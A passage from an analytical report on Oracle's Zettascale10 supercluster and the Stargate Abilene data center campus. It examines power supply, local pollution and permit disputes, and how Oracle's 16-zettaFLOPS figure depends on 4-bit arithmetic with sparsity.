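OpenAI had planned to enlarge the campus to 2.1 GW but, according to Epoch AI, decided to put the extra capacity at other locations. Fortune (2026) reported on March 27 that Microsoft was taking over the project after OpenAI declined to pursue it.

Crusoe (2026) announced the new project the same day, with two buildings and an on-site power plant for Microsoft. The 900 MW site is next to the Stargate campus, and Crusoe expects to supply power to the first building in mid-2027. CoStar reported that Noelle Walsh, Microsoft's president of cloud operations and innovation, said the company wanted "access to reliable and responsible infrastructure at scale". That is a reason to want more data centers in general, but neither it nor OpenAI's preference for other locations explains why the same site suited Microsoft and not OpenAI.

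Crusoe now expects Abilene to total 2.1 GW, but that figure combines Microsoft's capacity with the Stargate campus's. Even if OpenAI had taken all of it, the site would have held only about 710,000 Blackwell GPUs at the present power per GPU. Oracle cannot build a maximum-size Zettascale10 cluster on the remaining 1.2 GW.

### Sudden changes in load

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment. If a large load suddenly appears or disappears, generators cannot adjust at once, and the grid's frequency and voltage move away from normal. Most large customers run many machines that switch on and off at different times, which evens out their demand, but in synchronous training all the GPUs pause and resume together.

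At Abilene's power draw per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs needs about 200 MW of IT power at full load, roughly as much as 200,000 American homes. OpenAI and its partners increase the load of large jobs slowly to avoid destabilizing the grid. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* mentions this to explain why packets lost in the first minutes of a job matter little, since the GPUs are not yet running at full speed. The paper does not specify how slowly the load rises or at which sites.

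Even with a gradual start, demand still dips whenever the GPUs wait for data, and it can collapse if a job crashes. The permit file contains only hints of how Abilene might deal with these drops. The plan of the gas plant, last revised in December 2024, includes seven load banks and space for a future battery unit. A battery could absorb electricity when the GPUs pause and release it when they resume. Load banks turn electricity into heat, so they could replace some of the missing demand after a crash, but power plants also use them to test generators. The plan does not state their purpose and is labeled "not for construction", so it is only weak evidence of what Crusoe intended and does not show what the site does today.

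### Effects on the neighborhood

Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran with two children, lives about 500 yards from the gas plant. She told Floodlight that she learned of the project only after construction began in the summer of 2024, when dust blew over her home. Since then, traffic has at times blocked her driveway, and trash has collected along the fences. She tried to sell the house but got no offers. Her neighbor Paul Daniel also said that nobody told him about the project until it was too late to leave.

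Crusoe replied that it takes quality-of-life concerns seriously and that its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements in Abilene. OpenAI did not respond to Floodlight's requests for comment.

The largest dispute is over air pollution. Under the permits, the turbines and diesel generators may release over 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, plus 1,000 tons of other pollutants. The greenhouse gas figure is about what ten gas turbines of this kind would emit running at full power all year. If Crusoe uses the turbines only as backup, actual emissions will be a small fraction of that amount.

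Crusoe obtained these permits through simplified procedures that require no public notice or environmental study. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that the state should have considered the whole project in one permit. He believes that dividing it up could violate federal policy. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality responded that it only issues permits that comply with state and federal rules.

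Crusoe's consultants acknowledge in the permit file that the site could emit more than 100 tons a year each of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. This makes it a "major source" that needs a federal operating permit, which Crusoe applied for in January 2025. Separate rules govern permission to build, so the classification does not prove Buckheit right.

Crusoe has also applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more diesel generators. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists proposed emissions of 760 tons of nitrogen oxides and 870 tons of carbon monoxide a year, after exhaust treatment. This time the process includes an environmental review and public comment. The application predates the agreement with Microsoft, and the summary mentions only "data center buildings",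 so it is unclear how much of the new power would go to the Stargate campus.

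## What the 16 zettaFLOPS figure measures

Oracle did not explain how it arrived at 16 zettaFLOPS, its figure for how fast the supercluster's GPUs could calculate. The figure implies 20 petaFLOPS per GPU, which matches NVIDIA's rating for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers with a shortcut called sparsity. NVIDIA's data sheet rates a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs at 1,440 petaFLOPS for this arithmetic, or 20 per GPU, and the newer GB300 rack has the same rating. No other number format on either rack's data sheet gives 20 petaFLOPS per GPU.

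### Number formats and sparsity

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. A 64-bit floating-point number (FP64) holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and scientists use it for simulations in which small rounding errors can build up. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible bit patterns, an 8-bit number has 256 and a 4-bit number (FP4) has 16. NVIDIA's 4-bit format can represent only zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor to cover a wider range. Neural networks can tolerate this coarse rounding because each result is a sum of many products, and the errors partly cancel out.

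Shorter numbers are faster to process. The circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more circuits fit on a chip, and the GPU has fewer bits to fetch from memory. On a GB200, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the rate, and going from 8 to 4 doubles it again.

A rating can double again if it assumes sparsity, meaning that many of the model's values are zero. A chip can save time by skipping multiplications by zero, but NVIDIA's GPUs do this only when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, with half of the values in each small group equal to zero. The chip then does half the multiplications, but NVIDIA counts all of them in its ratings with sparsity. Most models don't have this pattern, so engineers have to set half of the values to zero and usually retrain the model to recover its accuracy. Epoch AI warns that ratings with sparsity are double the number that applies to most uses.

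The table shows the peak for each format. Where the two Blackwell versions differ, they have separate rows.

| Number format | Per GPU (petaFLOPS) | 800,000 GPUs (zettaFLOPS) | Abilene's estimated 400,000 GPUs (zettaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit with sparsity | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 4-bit without sparsity, GB300 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| 4-bit without sparsity, GB200 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 10 | 8 | 4 |
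| 8-bit without sparsity | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 16-bit without sparsity | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 64-bit, GB200 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 64-bit, GB300 | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |

On one GB300 page, NVIDIA describes the 8-bit rate of 720 petaFLOPS per rack as excluding sparsity, but a footnote on another page implies that it includes sparsity. The footnote is probably right, because SemiAnalysis lists 5 petaFLOPS per GB200 chip without sparsity and reports in *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* that the 8-bit rate is unchanged for the GB300.

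Epoch AI's estimate for the completed Abilene campus, 2.02 zettaFLOPS, agrees with the table. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity because, as far as its researchers know, most leading models are trained that way. On the same basis, an H100 GPU performs 1.979 petaFLOPS, so the campus has the capacity of about 1,019,000 H100s. Oracle's counting method would give the same chips a peak of 8 zettaFLOPS, because using shorter numbers doubles the figure and counting sparsity doubles it again.

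### The "10X" headline

In the headline of its October 2025 release, Oracle advertised "10X the amount of zettaFLOPS of peak performance" without naming a baseline. The likely baseline is the 2024 cluster, since Oracle describes Zettascale10 as an evolution of it. Oracle's 2024 release gave that cluster's peak as 2.4 zettaFLOPS, so 16 zettaFLOPS is a 6.7-fold increase. Nearly all of the increase comes from the larger number of GPUs, since the figure per GPU rose by only 9 percent.

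The new peak is 6.7 times that of Oracle's previous product, so the headline's tenfold claim overstates the gain by about half, which is too much to explain by rounding. A tenfold increase would require either a new peak of 24 zettaFLOPS or an old one of 1.6. The other clusters in the 2024 release are even further from a tenfold increase. The largest with H200 chips had a peak of 0.26 zettaFLOPS, which would make the increase about 62-fold. Oracle may have had another system in mind.

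The 2024 release's figures for different chips aren't directly comparable, because Oracle apparently used the fastest number format each chip supports. It listed 16,384 H100 GPUs at 65 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a thousandth of a zettaFLOPS), or about 4 petaFLOPS each, which is the H100's 8-bit rate with sparsity. The Blackwell figure of 18 petaFLOPS is a 4-bit rate, which the H100 doesn't support. These figures make Blackwell look 4.6 times as fast as an H100, but at 8 bits it is about 2.3 times as fast.

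### Comparison with the TOP500

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine, a Chinese system in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 list with 2.198 exaFLOPS (TOP500, 2026). Oracle's 16 zettaFLOPS is about 7,300 times that number, but the ratio is meaningless because it compares the theoretical peak for 4-bit arithmetic with a measured result for 64-bit arithmetic.

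heise online's *Zettascale10*, an October 2025 article from the German technology news site, converts Oracle's figure to 64 bits. With perfect scaling, it puts 800,000 GPUs at 32 exaFLOPS, still the fastest supercomputer in the world "by a huge margin". That is correct for GB200 chips. On the GB300, however, NVIDIA gave up most of the 64-bit performance in favor of AI work, and 800,000 of them would have a 64-bit peak of only 1.1 exaFLOPS. LineShine's theoretical peak is 2.736. A cluster advertised at 16 zettaFLOPS could therefore have twelve times LineShine's 64-bit peak or less than half of it, depending on the version of Blackwell inside.

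HPL-MxP is a more suitable test for AI hardware because it allows lower precision for much of the calculation. The supercomputer maker HPE (2025) reported that its El Capitan system in California ranked first on this test in November 2025. Oracle's announcement contains no result from either benchmark.

A fast commercial cluster may have no TOP500 score because its owner would have to take GPUs away from paying customers to run Linpack. The list is also becoming a poorer guide to where new hardware goes. Only 27 systems on the November list were new, the fewest ever, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the decline to demand from AI data centers.

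### From peak to useful work

Peak performance assumes that every arithmetic circuit is busy all the time. A program's utilization is the share of that peak it achieves, which varies widely with the task. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine reached about 80 percent of its theoretical peak on HPL. On HPCG, a benchmark that resembles many scientific programs more closely, it reached 22 petaFLOPS, or 0.8 percent of peak. HPL reuses each piece of data many times after fetching it. HPCG does little arithmetic on each piece, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for memory.

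AI models can run into the same limit when they answer users. A Blackwell GPU can read 8 terabytes a second from its memory, or 16 trillion 4-bit numbers. To produce the next word for one user, it does one multiplication and one addition with each of the model's numbers. That is 32 trillion operations a second, about 0.3 percent of a GB200's 4-bit peak without sparsity. To reach that peak, the GPU would have to use each number it reads for more than 300 users at once. This simple estimate leaves out the memory needed for each user's conversation, which makes the problem harder.

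Memory slows training less because the GPU processes many words together. But training still loses time, for example when GPUs wait for data from one another or repeat work after a crash. OpenAI does not appear to have published the utilization of its training runs at Abilene, so any figure for useful work there is an assumption.

If a run on 100,000 of Abilene's GPUs achieved 40 percent of their 8-bit peak without sparsity, its useful rate would be 0.2 zettaFLOPS, out of a peak of 0.5. By Oracle's method, the same GPUs would be rated at 2 zettaFLOPS, ten times the useful rate. In 90 days the run would perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, which would take nine days at the advertised rate. The advertised rate would be about 13 times the useful rate at 30 percent utilization and eight times at 50 percent.

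A data center's GPUs also don't all run all the time. Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Power is a poor measure of useful computation because a GPU waiting for data still uses electricity, but the estimate suggests that a whole campus does less computation over a year than its best training run would imply.

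### The critics and the case for Oracle's figure

Trade journalists noticed the missing number format from the start. In September 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Oracle team up for Zettascale cluster* labeled the 2.4 zettaFLOPS figure "FP4/INT8", though only FP4 fits NVIDIA's ratings. A year later, The Register's *Oracle aims to bring another 18 zettaFLOPS online in 2H 2026* identified the new figure as "sparse FP4". heise online called Oracle's use of 4-bit numbers a "trick".

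This is the most justified of the complaints. Format and sparsity change the result eightfold between the table's first row and its 16-bit row, and Oracle could have stated both in a few words. Calling this a "trick" goes a little far, because anyone with NVIDIA's data sheet can work out the format by division, but customers shouldn't have to do that.

Other critics objected that Oracle had added up chip specifications instead of testing a machine. The version of Oracle's 2024 announcement published by AIwire (2024), which covers scientific and technical AI, described the 2.4 zettaFLOPS as "theoretical", while Oracle's own release used "unprecedented". TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* pointed out in 2025 that 16 zettaFLOPS equals the combined performance of 800,000 top-end GPUs and that Oracle had provided no independent verification.

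Peak figures are customary in the industry. NVIDIA gave the same figure as Oracle, 2.4 zettaflops, in its post on the 2024 cluster and called it "peak AI compute".

NVIDIA likewise rates a tray of four GB200 GPUs at 80 petaflops of "AI performance" without giving the number format. Oracle also wrote "up to" and "peak", so its figure isn't false. But industry custom is a weak reason to publish only a peak, since the TOP500 lists a measured result next to each theoretical peak. The figure also doesn't measure the network, which is the part of Zettascale10 that Oracle designed. It is the sum of the GPUs' individual peaks, so it would be the same for 800,000 GPUs with a slow network or no network.

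Companies do use 4-bit arithmetic to run models, which is a better argument for Oracle's figure. NVIDIA promotes FP4 for that purpose and 8-bit formats for training, and SemiAnalysis tracks the accuracy and speed of 4-bit and 8-bit versions. This use supports a peak of 8 zettaFLOPS with GB200 chips or 12 with GB300s, but reaching 16 also requires sparsity.

Researchers have also begun to train models in 4-bit formats, usually keeping the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. If leading developers adopt this method widely, Epoch AI's 8-bit measure will understate what Blackwell chips can do in training. For now, Epoch AI treats 8 bits as the norm, so 4 zettaFLOPS is the fairest estimate of peak training performance for 800,000 Blackwell chips.

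TechRadar also stressed that the system did not yet exist and that only its rollout would show whether the design worked. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expected demand for such a cluster but cautioned in Network World's *Oracle's big bet for AI* that such systems take a while to reach volume production. OpenAI has since carried out a training run at Abilene, which removes part of this objection, but the objection still holds for a cluster of 800,000 GPUs.

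### The largest AI supercomputer in the cloud

Abilene is second in Epoch AI's late 2026 ranking of the world's AI sites by computing capacity, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
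| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Abilene ranks second on the assumption that all eight buildings are running. With only the six that Oracle had delivered by September, the campus would have 764,000 H100-equivalents and rank fifth, just behind Fairwater Atlanta. New Carlisle, where Amazon supplies computing capacity to Anthropic, has more IT power than Abilene in either case.

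The words "in the cloud" could make Oracle's claim easier to support, since they limit the comparison to computers that a company rents to customers. If that excludes Colossus 2, a complete Abilene campus would be the largest cloud site on Epoch AI's list. But the list ranks sites, and the buildings at a site may not share a network, so it cannot show which company has the largest single supercomputer. Epoch AI's database also covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, although Epoch AI gives priority to the biggest sites.

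A full Zettascale10 cluster with Blackwell chips would lead the ranking with about two million H100-equivalents, 37 percent more than Colossus 2.
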